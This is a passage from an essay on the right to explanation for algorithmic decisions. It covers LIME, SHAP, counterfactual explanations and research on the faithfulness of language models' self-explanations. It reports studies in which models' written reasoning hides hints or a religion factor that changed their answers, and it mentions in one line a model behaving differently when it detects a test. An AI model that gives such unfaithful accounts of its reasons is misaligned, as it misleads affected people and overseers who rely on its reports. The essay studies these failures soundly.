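They also object that defenders of the right demand more justification for automated decisions than for comparable decisions in science policy. A health ministry may rely on a complicated epidemic model to decide whether to close schools, and few people think every parent has a right to an explanation of the model. Vredenburgh can avoid part of this objection, because her argument applies to any institution with that sort of power, whether or not it uses algorithms. She could also point out that closing schools applies a general policy to everyone, whereas the bank has judged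 one person, who may know that it has her facts wrong.

Karlan and Kugelberg concede that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision. They think these cases are too rare and scattered to support something as weighty as a right. But rarity does not usually count against this kind of safeguard. Every defendant may see the evidence against them, even if few defendants are innocent, because nobody knows in advance which ones are.

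Suppose the bank refuses 10,000 people a year, and 50 of them are refused because of defaults by someone else with the same name. An auditor's sample of 200 refused files will include one of these 50 on average, and the auditor may not recognise the mistake, since nothing in the file looks odd. Each of the 50 applicants would recognise it as soon as she saw it.

Karlan and Kugelberg could make the strong reply that the 50 need to see their files, not an explanation of the network. That is true when the error is as glaring as a stranger's defaults, but less true when the applicant would never think to look for it. If the network treats a missing phone number as a sign of fraud, for example, she needs to know that it counted against her. *A right to explanation for algorithmic credit decisions in the UK* (2025) reports that many countries, including the United States, Canada and China, already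 give credit applicants a right to some explanation, so lenders are evidently able to provide one.

### What the refused applicant could ask for

On Vredenburgh's view, the applicant can ask for the rule. The bank should tell her what it requires of borrowers, why, and what generally helps people meet the requirement, and someone should help her for free if she can't make sense of the answer. A summary of the rule that poorly matches the network's behavior would not satisfy her claim.

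Lazar's argument gives a loan applicant less as an individual and more as a citizen. She may never receive a letter about her own case, but if lenders' scores have become a way of governing people, her representatives or a regulator must be able to find out what the scores depend on, how easily they flip and who approved them.

The duties of consideration support the affected person's claim to be told which factors counted and what evidence was left out. The loan officer must know that the defaults weighed heavily, and should ask whether the file omits anything about them. The applicant might need to be told this too, because she is the one who knows about the hospital.

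On Taylor's view, the person affected should look at how the system treats people in general. Karlan and Kugelberg would not give her a right to an explanation in ordinary cases, though they could support audits and a chance to correct her file.

None of these arguments shows that she, or anyone acting for her, is owed an account of the whole model. The duty not to use inadmissible evidence comes closest, because nobody can list in advance every stand-in for ethnicity that a network might have found. But the bank can test whether borrowers from different ethnic groups who repaid equally well received different scores. If they did, the bank would know that something was wrong before it knew which stand-in was responsible. The test could miss two stand-ins whose effects cancel out.

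## Whether partial explanations track what the system does

If the bank owes the refused applicant only a partial explanation, that explanation has to be accurate. Banks usually rely on post hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model gives its output. A language model can also explain its own decisions. Researchers have tested how accurate both kinds are, with mixed results.

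### How LIME works

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, the method which showed that an image classifier was labelling animals as wolves because of snow in the background. LIME explains one decision at a time and can be used by anyone able to run the model, even without access to its inner workings.

1. LIME makes many altered copies of the input. It deletes words from a text, greys out patches of a photograph or varies the figures in a loan file.
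2. It runs the model on every copy and records the outputs.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is smaller the more the copy differs from the original.
4. It fits a simple model to the recorded outputs, usually a weighted sum of a few factors, so that it matches best on the copies closest to the original.

If f(z) is the real model's output for a copy z, g(z) is the simple model's output and π(z) is the copy's weight, LIME looks for the g that minimises

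Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²,

with a limit on how many factors g may use. The explanation is the list of weights in g.

Suppose a lender calculates

score = income × (1 − debt share),

where income is in tens of thousands of euros a year and the debt share is the part of it that goes on debts. The lender accepts anyone who scores at least 1.8. Ana has an income of 4 and a debt share of 0.5, so she scores 2.0 and gets a loan. Ben has an income of 2 and a debt share of 0.2, so he scores 1.6 and does not.

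If LIME's copies stay close to Ana's file, her weights are 0.5 for income and −4 for debt share. Ben's are 0.8 and −2. Each pair is accurate for small changes to that person's file. Another 1,000 euros of income would raise Ana's score by 0.05, as her weights predict. But if Ben calculated his score with Ana's weights, he would get 2.0 − (0.5 × 2) + (4 × 0.3) = 2.2 and wrongly expect a loan. Ana's weights would also mislead her if her income and debt share changed a lot. With an income of 8 and a debt share of 0.1, she would score 7.2, but her weights predict 5.6.

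Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation that is accurate near one case may not hold elsewhere. They add that when a model's behaviour is very uneven even close to the case, there may be no accurate weighted sum. LIME can measure how well its simple model fits the copies, so a bank could report the fit along with the weights.

### SHAP and counterfactual explanations

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, divides up a score instead of measuring how it would change. It assigns each factor a share of the difference between the applicant's score and a baseline, which is the model's average output for a comparison group. The four figures behind the refused applicant's score of 0.8 had this form, with a baseline of 0.4.

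The sharing rule comes from game theory. SHAP switches the factors from their baseline values to the applicant's values one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change each factor makes. With Ben as the baseline for Ana, switching income first raises the score from 1.6 to 3.2, and switching the debt share then lowers it to 2.0. In the other order, the debt share lowers the score to 1.0 and income raises it to 2.0. Income therefore gets the average of 1.6 and 1.0, which is 1.3, and the debt share gets −0.9. These add up to 0.4, the difference between Ben's score and Ana's.

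An exact SHAP calculation for d factors needs 2^(d−1) combinations per factor (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*). That number doubles with each extra factor and reaches 32,768 with 16 factors. In practice, programs estimate the answer from random samples.

A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input that would have changed the decision. Ben would have got the loan with an income of 22,500 euros, or with a debt share of 10 percent. Anyone who can run the model can confirm both statements. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) calls tools that test claims in this way "inherently faithful", because running the model settles whether the claim is true. It warns that a test is inconclusive if the altered input describes an impossible situation or changes several things at once. Such claims are also narrow, and Ben could not learn from either of his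 that extra income counts for less when an applicant has heavier debts.

### Disagreement between methods

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-one had often seen two methods disagree about the same prediction. One remembered a refused loan for which, according to one explanation, a bankruptcy had contributed to the refusal, while according to another it had made refusal less likely.

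The researchers then applied six methods to a range of models, including a neural network trained on seven facts about each defendant in the COMPAS data. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods ranked those facts in roughly opposite orders for several defendants. Agreement was worse for news articles, where most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same positions. But LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely about which patches of a photograph mattered. When the researchers showed practitioners conflicting explanations, in 86 percent of responses the practitioners either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as preferring a favourite method, or admitted that they did not know what to do.

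Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things. Suppose the lender's baseline is a customer with an income of 6 and the same debt share as Ana. SHAP then gives Ana's income a value of −1, since she earns less than that customer, while LIME gives it a positive weight, since earning more would raise her score. Both are correct, but a letter that reports either number to Ana as "the effect of your income" is misleading unless it explains what the number measures.

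*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) shows a milder version of the problem in credit. LIME and SHAP shared eight of their ten most important factors but ordered them differently. LIME ranked home ownership first, while SHAP ranked it eleventh. A bank could fairly tell its customers that all eight shared factors matter, but it would have little basis for saying which matters most.

It is harder to excuse a method that gives different explanations of the same decision. Hwang and colleagues ran SHAP twice on one refused loan, using the same model and file. The first run gave the size of the loan, its duration and the applicant's existing credit as the top three factors. The second gave her savings, her current account and her credit history. The runs differed only in their comparison cases, which were sampled at random. Each run used 100 of these, a common number in SHAP's own tutorials.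 The researchers found the problem across several datasets, even when the model was very confident of its prediction, and they recommend treating a single run as one draw from a range of possible explanations. One alternative way of choosing the comparison cases gave steadier results, but these could be far from the result SHAP gave with all the data, so getting the same explanation repeatedly does not prove that it is right.

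### Equally good models with different explanations

Explanations can also change when the bank replaces its model with an equally good one. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) made 93,510 comparisons between models on 24 datasets. Tree-based models and linear models received systematically different explanations even when their predictions were identical. This difference need not be a mistake, because two models can agree about every real applicant and still differ on the artificial combinations of facts that LIME and SHAP feed them.

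*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that a ranking of correlated factors can't always be faithful, stable and free of ties. Suppose income and savings rise and fall together, so that one accurate model relies mostly on income and another, just as accurate, relies mostly on savings. A faithful ranking must put income first for one model and savings first for the other, but a stable ranking must be the same for both. The bank can avoid the theorem by giving up stability and explaining only the model it uses. But an applicant told in March to build up her savings may then find in April, after the bank has retrained its network, that she should have raised her income.

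An explanation can fail when the mix of applicants changes, even if the model stays the same. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) proves that an explanation that works for common cases can contain errors about rare ones, and that a modest shift in the data can expose those errors. If all of a lender's customers resembled Ana, her weights would seem to explain its decisions well until people like Ben began to apply.

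Researchers can't always settle such disagreements by measuring which explanation is more faithful, because the measures can conflict too. One common measure is whether the cited factors alone reproduce the output, and another is whether removing them changes it. If either the defaults or the low income would have been enough for a refusal, an explanation that cites only the defaults scores well on the first measure and badly on the second. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines cases in which two measures rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. The choice between measures depends on what someone wants to know. An applicant who wants to qualify next year needs the second, since paying off the defaults won't help her if her low income alone is enough for a refusal.

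### When an attribution is no better than guessing

The most severe result about SHAP concerns what people infer from it. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2024) considers someone who knows only a factor's SHAP value and wants to know how the model would respond if that factor changed. They might ask whether more income would help, or whether the output depends on the factor at all.

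Their theorem covers every method with two properties that SHAP has. The contributions must add up to the difference from the baseline, and a factor that acts independently of the others must get the same value as it would alone. Take any rule for inferring the model's behaviour from such values. Call its guaranteed success rate on models that respond to the factor its sensitivity, and its guaranteed success rate on models that do not its specificity. Then

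specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin toss scores 0.5 on each, so no rule can guarantee better than guessing. The theorem applies to any class of models flexible enough to include simple functions made of straight pieces, which covers most neural networks.

SHAP values depend partly on how the model treats the baseline cases, which may be nothing like the applicant. For any behaviour near the applicant and any SHAP value, there is a network that has both. When Ana is compared with the customer who earns 6 and has the same debt share, her debt share gets a SHAP value of zero, yet cutting that share from 0.5 to 0.4 would raise her score from 2.0 to 2.4. It would therefore be wrong to infer from the zero that her debts don't matter. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a published analysis of clinical trials that made this inference, treating entry criteria with values near zero as having no effect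 on trial results.

A theorem about guarantees does not rule out that SHAP might do well on the models people really build, so the researchers tested it. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval, and varied single factors by up to 10 percent of their range to see how the networks' outputs changed. In almost every test, inferences from SHAP were about as good as guesses. LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets but no better than guessing on images.

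SHAP's defenders can fairly say that its values correctly divide a score and were never meant to answer these questions. But the values are little help to an applicant, who mostly wants to know what would change the decision. The researchers propose running the model on many altered inputs instead. In one example with ten factors, about 20,000 runs would detect over 90 percent of the cases in which the model responds to a factor, with no false alarms, provided its output never changes too abruptly. For a loan network, this takes little computing time. A firm can also produce explanations that hide the true basis of its decisions, which is another reason to let an outsider run the model.

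### Language models that explain themselves

A welfare office that uses a language model to assess claims could ask it for its reasons. Many models also write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This text reads like an official's notes on a case, and investigators can learn a lot from it if it shows what influenced the answer.

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that a language model's written reasoning often does not reflect how it reached its answer. They added hints to the questions, for example by attributing an answer to an authority. The hints changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning gave other grounds for the new answers.

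Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a larger test in 2025, using six kinds of hint on models trained to reason at length. In cases where a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so longer reasoning is not evidence that a model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

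Later models vary widely in how often they acknowledge a hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using the same six kinds of hint and 498 multiple-choice questions. Rates of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7 percent to 89.9 percent, with a recent DeepSeek model the highest. How a model was trained mattered more than its size. By a rough count of keywords, models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5 percent of their private reasoning but only 28.6 percent of their final answers. A claimant who receives only the final answer would therefore see much less than an investigator who can read the reasoning. The exact rates are uncertain, because three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

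In these tests the hint was in the question, but a welfare office's model would also read emails and case notes. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies...*, tested 15 models on questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. Each model also received signs of the user's political or moral views, either in the user's message or in a document that a software tool had supposedly fetched. When the answer followed the user's views, the researchers checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor it. All 15 models recorded this less often when the signs came from a fetched document. All 15 also did so less often when they had to infer the user's views from raw material such as emails than when a summary stated them. The gap between messages and fetched documents ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points, and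 telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close it.

### The sentence about religion

Similar omissions occur in lending decisions, a less artificial setting than hints and user preferences. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven language models act as loan officers on 2,500 invented applications. Another model proposed factors that might affect the decisions and wrote two versions of each application that differed in only one factor. The researchers looked for factors that shifted decisions but that the tested model rarely gave as reasons.

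Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence in the file linked them to a minority religion. When that sentence changed the decision, the model's stated reasons included religion in only 12.4 percent of cases. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the stated reason for rejecting the one without the sentence was a high debt-to-income ratio, while the other was approved on the grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio.

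An applicant who received the rejection would have a clear, relevant and legally respectable reason, but couldn't tell that it was incomplete. The debt ratio may well have played a part, but she would naturally and wrongly infer that anyone else with her finances would also have been refused.

### Evidence that self-explanations are informative

Other tests are more favourable. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used a version of Zerilli's criterion, that an explanation should help people predict what the system does. They asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to make and explain decisions about heart disease, income, moral dilemmas and other matters. Five other language models then predicted what each would decide in a similar case, first without its explanation and then with it. The researchers measured the gain as

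(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

The gain is the share of errors that explanations remove, so raising accuracy from 70 to 80 percent is a gain of 0.33. The models' gains ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. Their explanations were also more useful than those written by other models, even stronger ones, that had made the same decision. This suggests that a model has some information about itself that an outsider lacks.

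*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence of this. The researchers trained GPT-4o to imitate the choices of 100 imaginary people, each of whom gave random weights to five features of, say, a flat or a loan. The model saw the choices but not the weights. When asked how much each feature counted, it gave answers that correlated at 0.54 with the weights it was actually using, where 1 would be perfect. Without the training, the correlation was only 0.10, so common sense does not explain the result. Training the model to report some people's weights raised the correlation for other people's to 0.74.

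These results make it hard to dismiss self-explanations as invention, but such explanations are a weak basis for justifying a decision about one person. Even the best explanations in Mayne and colleagues' study removed only just over a third of the prediction errors. For 5 to 15 percent of the explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car kill four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it preferred not to intervene when the numbers were equal. But when the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men.

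*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that asking a model to explain itself may change its decision, and that the same model can give different answers and explanations for the same input. One faithful explanation is therefore poor evidence that the next will be faithful. An office could trace the model's circuits to check a particular explanation, but that takes hours even for a short prompt.

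### Whether leaving something out is unfaithful

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that tests with hints count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. Any short account of a model's calculations must omit most of them, and a hint might be omitted for the same reason.

If a model leaves a hint out of its written reasoning only to be brief, it should mention the hint in some of its attempts at the same question. One study tested this by having small models answer each question 128 times. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned it rose to nearly 90 percent for one model but stayed below 50 percent for the others. When the hint was a mark beside the correct answer or a hidden label, further attempts made little difference. The study also found that reasoning that never mentions a hint can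 still carry some of the hint's influence to the answer, so the reasoning is not always made up after the model has settled on an answer.

They are right that silence about a hint does not make the rest of the reasoning false. But a claimant gets one letter, not sixteen, and some omissions matter more than others. She loses nothing if the letter leaves out how the model parsed her date of birth, but if her religion decided the case and the letter doesn't mention it, she loses the fact she most needed.

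### Useful falsehoods

Some philosophers defend even explanations that include strictly false statements. Páez compares them to simplified scientific models, and allows minor falsehoods if the central claims are true. Will Fleisher made a similar argument in 2022 against the charge that methods such as LIME merely rationalise a model's outputs. He thinks people should regard the simple stand-in as an idealised model of the complex one. Physicists idealise too when they treat gas molecules as points that take up no space. Real molecules do take up space, but the resulting law explains why a sealed can bursts in a fire, because their size makes almost no difference there. At very high pressures their size does matter, and the law gives wrong answers.

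Emily Sullivan agreed in a 2024 paper that an explanation can contain falsehoods and still be acceptable, so Rudin's complaint that explanations of opaque models "must be wrong" is not enough to reject them. But she argued that researchers have to show that a particular distortion serves its purpose, as physicists have done for gases. She judged that the leading methods for ranking factors and generating counterfactuals did not yet meet this standard, though she suggested ways to improve them.

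Ana's weights would pass if the lender told her the range over which they hold. They treat a curved relationship as a straight line, which is false, but for changes of a few thousand euros the error is too small to affect any decision she might make. If she doesn't know the range, the weights could lead her to make a bad plan. Whether a simplification is harmless therefore depends partly on what people will use it for. Weights that are accurate enough for Ana would mislead an engineer who wants to know how the network behaves in general.

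Checking the factors that an explanation cites is not enough to rule out deception, because an explanation can also mislead by what it omits. In the religion case, the model cited the debt ratio, and a lower ratio might really have changed its answer, but the explanation falsely implied that the factors it left out didn't matter. A simplification is harmless if the omitted factors make no difference to the reader's question, so that changing one should not alter the decision, or at least the reader's judgement of it. Omitting a factor that would have changed that judgement is deceptive, even if the model did not intend to deceive anyone.

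An office can test for this by running the model on altered files, using methods like LIME and the model's own account to choose what to alter. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* recommends a similar division of labour. But factors that both sources miss will go untested. The approach of Arcuschin and colleagues helps because another model proposes factors from the files alone. It found some that earlier researchers had not tested, such as fluency in Spanish and the formality of an applicant's writing. It can still find only factors that the second model proposes, and it needs many cases. An effect of 3.7 percentage points would change the number of approvals by about seven in 200 applications, which a small lender could easily attribute to chance.

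## Whether algorithms should meet a higher standard than people

Loan officers also leave things out when they explain their decisions, sometimes without knowing it. If a bank may rely on an officer whose brain nobody can follow, it seems inconsistent to reject a network because nobody can follow that either. Zerilli used this comparison in his later case for explanations in terms of reasons, but its fullest statement is in an earlier paper by Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

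1. People accept the decisions of judges, doctors and loan officers without a complete account of what happened in their brains.
2. Opaque algorithms can be as transparent as these people in the ways that matter for justifying a decision.
3. If a certain degree of transparency is enough for people, it is enough for algorithms.
4. So opaque algorithms do not need to be more transparent than people.

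In support of the first premise, Zerilli and colleagues point out that even judges, whose reasoning the law constrains more than most people's, keep much of it hidden. Appeal courts rarely overturn a trial judge's use of discretion. A judge may decide which outcome is fair and then search for precedents that support it. When she says how much weight she gave each factor in sentencing, nobody asks how her brain arrived at those weights.

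To support the second premise, they give examples of explanations an algorithm's operator could provide. A car insurer could tell a driver that her age and experience lowered her predicted risk, that night driving raised it, and that she would have got the cheapest rate by doing no more than a tenth of her driving at night. They compare this explanation to a judge's sentencing remarks.

Zerilli and colleagues support a legal right to explanation and object only to making it more demanding for machines than for people. They think the standard should depend on what is at stake. Parole decisions need regular independent review whoever makes them, while a web search engine might need only a certificate before it goes into use. They accuse the Lords committee of a double standard because it would let regulators insist on more transparent systems, even if they are less accurate, in fields where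 human decision-makers could not meet the same demand.

They allow one exception. If algorithms became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people, regulators could fairly hold them to a higher standard in those respects. They see no similar case for a higher standard of transparency, since nobody, to their knowledge, has argued that algorithms could be more transparent than people.

### What people know about their own reasons

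The best-known evidence that people misreport their reasons comes from a 1977 article by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson. In one experiment, 52 shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none of them mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether position had played a part, virtually all of them denied it.

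In another experiment, which was closer to a job interview, students watched a film of a teacher with a foreign accent, who was friendly in one version and cold in the other. Those who saw the cold version mostly found his accent and appearance irritating. They believed these traits had made them dislike him, but in fact their dislike had affected how they judged the traits.

These results are less informative about how often people are wrong. Nisbett and Wilson openly chose situations in which they expected people to make mistakes. The stockings were also identical, so the shoppers had no good reason to discover. A loan officer who prefers a solvent applicant to an insolvent one, by contrast, may well be right about why. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that researchers have confused a decision-making process with its causes. On this view, the shoppers' ignorance of what caused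 their choice doesn't show that they were wrong about the process of choosing. This may be a sound defence of introspection, but it doesn't help a refused applicant, who wants to know what influenced the decision.

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than 26 percent of the swaps. In the other cases they explained a choice they hadn't made, and some cited features, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. But *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters 2022) notes that participants had given no reasons for their original choices. The experiment shows that people can sincerely invent reasons, but not whether they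 could have explained their original choices.

*Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* (2026) provides some evidence from more realistic decisions, in which experts and language models assessed disability cases. Experts who gave lower ratings of how well people functioned did not grant the benefit significantly more often, and the same was true of the models. A study of this kind could have missed a weak relationship, but functioning is exactly what an assessor would be expected to cite as a reason.

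Language models often misreport their reasons too. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) inferred from models' choices which attribute of the options was driving them, then compared it with the attribute the models reported. The reports were right for about 57 percent of choices about drugs, 70 percent about policy and 56 percent about software. There is no comparable figure for people, and Peters knew of no study that had tested whether human or AI explanations predict decisions better. The second premise is therefore plausible in the loose sense that people and models are both often wrong about their own reasons, but nobody has shown that they are equally wrong.

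If officials often misreport their reasons, perhaps people should trust officials less, and a refused applicant should want more than the official's word. Parity requires the same standard for algorithms and human decision-makers, and a society could achieve that by asking more of the humans.

### Why human deciders seem easier to understand

Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, tested why people worry less about opaque human decisions than opaque algorithmic ones. They asked about 1,200 people online to rate from 1 to 7 how well they understood the way a human or an algorithm makes a certain decision. Half gave their rating immediately, and the other half first had to explain the process in detail.

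| Decision | Human, rated immediately | Algorithm, rated immediately | Human, after explaining | Algorithm, after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of reoffending | 5.35 | 3.96 | 3.22 | 3.03 |
| Job interview | 5.92 | 4.15 | 3.74 | 2.94 |
| Diagnosis from a scan | 4.69 | 3.17 | 2.94 | 2.61 |

Trying to explain the process lowered all the ratings, but lowered those for humans more. Afterward, the judge was rated only slightly higher than the algorithm, while the recruiter was still rated 0.8 higher.

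Bonezzi and colleagues think people imagine how they would decide and assume other humans decide the same way. In a further experiment, they told some participants that ordinary people are good at judging who will reoffend and others that ordinary people are bad at it. The first group rated their understanding of a judge at 4.64 and the second at 3.76, but both rated their understanding of an algorithm at about 4. In another experiment, participants who first described how they differed from a radiologist said they understood the radiologist less.

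These experiments reveal a poor reason for demanding more of algorithms, but there might still be good ones. The participants also knew nothing about the particular judge or algorithm, so the results may not apply where a court publishes its reasons. In a 2022 article for the British Psychological Society, *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable as those made by algorithms*, Emma Young suggests that a judge's success in a long and competitive career is another reason to trust them. An algorithm could similarly earn trust through a record of good decisions. Bonezzi and colleagues warn that strict transparency rules could keep out algorithms more accurate than the people they would replace. Young replies that there must first be clear evidence that algorithms are more accurate in hiring, health care and punishment.

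### Faulty designs and unreadable features

Responding to Zerilli and colleagues, the philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argue that algorithms can be more transparent than people, at least in their design. They describe two situations in which this matters.

The first is a faulty design. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 Max 8 crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. Its stabilising software relied on one sensor to measure the plane's angle, and when that sensor failed, the software pushed the nose down. One could explain this in terms of beliefs by saying that the software believed the nose was too high. But to prevent another crash, engineers had to know that one broken sensor was enough to produce that belief.

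Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that inner workings can matter when explaining people's behaviour too. If a neurological disorder makes someone shout insults, the disorder explains the shouting better than any supposed wish to offend. But doctors often can't trace behaviour to the brain, whereas engineers can usually inspect a program and change it. Günther and Kasirzadeh add that people are more responsible for a design they chose than for someone else's brain. They conclude that, by default, algorithms should be as transparent as is feasible at reasonable cost, even if nobody asks this much of people.

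This is a good answer to the claim that algorithms have no greater potential for transparency than people. It supports Rudin's demand that a bank use an interpretable model when one performs equally well. But a rule that requires only what is feasible cannot require complete understanding of a network that nobody knows how to understand. The investigators also did not need a complete account of the aircraft's software to see the danger of relying on one sensor. Zerilli's later article also makes an exception for malfunctions, so the two sides disagree less on this point than they seem to.

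The second situation involves what Günther and Kasirzadeh call a proper black box, whose internal features correspond to no idea that people have. They imagine a network that looks for dogs in pictures by combining the colour values of pixels, labelled x₁, x₂ and so on, into quantities such as

x₁⁷ × (1/x₂³) × x₄ × ∛x₅.

Perhaps the network would have found a dog if pixel x₂ had been blue. But nobody can turn this into a belief about dogs, and the same pixel might make no difference in another picture. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that such a network can't be explained in terms of reasons, so people have to rely on its design instead.

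Knowing the design may not help either. A patient who learns that a formula like this one determined her diagnosis still can't judge whether the diagnosis is right, and a biopsy would tell her more. Loan decisions and prison sentences have no such check before they take effect. If no one can interpret the deciding feature in those cases, the bank or court should not rely on it, even if someone has written it down in full.

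### Reasons as commitments

Peters accepts that people often misreport why they decided something, but denies that this makes them as opaque as algorithms. He argues that when people give reasons, they also commit themselves to acting on them in future. Suppose a recruiter rejects someone for lack of experience. If she then defends hiring someone equally inexperienced, with no new evidence, her colleagues will criticise her for inconsistency. To avoid this, she will try to follow the reason she gave, even if something else influenced her first decision.

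Later experiments on swapped photographs support him. When participants chose again between the same two faces, they tended to pick the one they had mistakenly defended. In a study of political opinions, Thomas Strandberg and colleagues falsely told people that they had taken the opposite view on a policy. Many accepted this and argued for that view, and their opinions still differed from their original ones a week later, especially if they had given reasons.

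A judge who wrongly cited age as the reason for a decision would feel some pressure to rely on age in later ones. The usual methods for explaining algorithms don't have this effect on the algorithm. Peters imagines a network that predicts reoffending from ethnicity, while a separate explanation tool wrongly cites age, which is correlated with ethnicity in the records. The tool's output won't make the network use age next time, so the error will continue until a programmer finds it.

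This is a real difference, but it concerns future cases. If ethnicity led the judge to detain a man, her resolve to consider only age from now on does not justify his detention. People can also commit to a bad reason, and the experiments show them adopting opinions they had never held. Complaints about inconsistency are rare, and Peters infers that people mostly live up to their stated reasons. But inconsistency is hard to detect from a single decision. An applicant doesn't know what the disability assessor decided in other cases, and the assessor may not remember.

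Peters also argues that an expert's hunches can have a sound basis. A doctor learns explicit rules in training and follows them until they become automatic, so she may make a sound judgement without remembering the reasons for it. A network, by contrast, finds its own correlations, which nobody may ever have examined. He concedes that experts can absorb stereotypes in the same way as they absorb rules.

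If he is right, the bank should keep its network consistent with the reasons it gives applicants, as a conscientious officer does with her own decisions. If it tells one applicant that she was refused because of two recent defaults, it should check whether the network judges later applicants by the same standard, and correct the network if it does not. Peters thinks that forcing a network to follow its explanations would sacrifice the accuracy that made it worth using, but checking a sample of decisions against the stated reasons need not do so. A language model can take account of reasons it gave earlier in a conversation, but it will not apply them to the next claimant unless someone designs the system to do so. Peters also wants people to know that an AI system's explanation does not commit it to anything in the way a person's does. The bank can do all of this without ever fully understanding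 the network.

### Strange errors

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants that opaque algorithms may be as transparent as people but rejects the third premise. He argues that people can accept a good deal of opacity in one another because the hidden processes of human minds are fairly stable, similar from person to person and safe, while those of AI systems differ from one system to the next and can change quickly. His extreme example is other writers' fear that an AI system could destroy humanity by carrying out its instructions in a bizarre way, such as turning the universe into paper clips. No human official would do that, even if she understood her own motives poorly.

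Zerilli and colleagues argue that prejudice is harder to remove from people than from algorithms, because in people it is tied to emotions such as fear, while algorithms mostly get it from data that someone could correct. Hill replies that human racism is at least predictable, and fears that AI "will take our racism and run with it", producing new forms that nobody knows how to look for.

Hill's argument requires only that human decision-making be safer than algorithmic decision-making. Calling it "safe" is generous, given the harm officials have done, but there is evidence for the comparison. Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, report that image classifiers have confidently identified a squirrel on a wet stone as a sea lion and a dragonfly on a lawn chair as a manhole cover, because they relied on the texture of the background. Tired people make mistakes too, but not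 of this kind. Someone who supervises loan officers knows roughly what to watch for, such as favouritism and fatigue, but would be unlikely to consider whether a missing phone number had affected a decision.

Hill's reply to the parity argument comes closest to supporting complete understanding, because the danger he describes is a process that no one has thought to test for. But he also says that the difference between AI and people might disappear if there were only one kind of opaque AI, if it changed slowly, and if people had observed it long enough to find it as predictable as a human being. So observation could in principle replace understanding. For a bank, that is a reason to keep a well-tested network unchanged instead of retraining it every month, since people would have to observe each new version before trusting it. Observation would not be enough for a language model that behaves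 differently when it detects a test.

### The same mistake everywhere

A lender who irrationally dislikes purple shoelaces does limited harm, because a rejected applicant can go to another lender. Creel and Hellman argue that the harm is no longer limited when one algorithm replaces thousands of separate decision-makers. More than a third of the hundred largest American companies used the same automated system to screen job candidates, so a quirk in that system could lead many employers to reject the same person.

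They call a selection method arbitrary if it serves the user's own aims less well than another method would. They don't think a single employer wrongs applicants merely by using such a method, because it has no duty to them to pursue its own profits efficiently. They make exceptions for criminal justice and broken promises, and think racial discrimination is wrong for other reasons. Anyone who thinks decision-makers owe people proper consideration will disagree, but the argument about scale doesn't depend on this. Being shut out of most jobs or loans is a serious harm that requires a justification. An arbitrary method provides none, and even a method that serves employers well may not provide a good enough one.

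Competition between software companies may not solve the problem. Systems trained on the same data often make the same mistakes, and good data are expensive. Creel and Hellman cite a finding that medical deep-learning systems disproportionately used data from patients in California, Massachusetts and New York.

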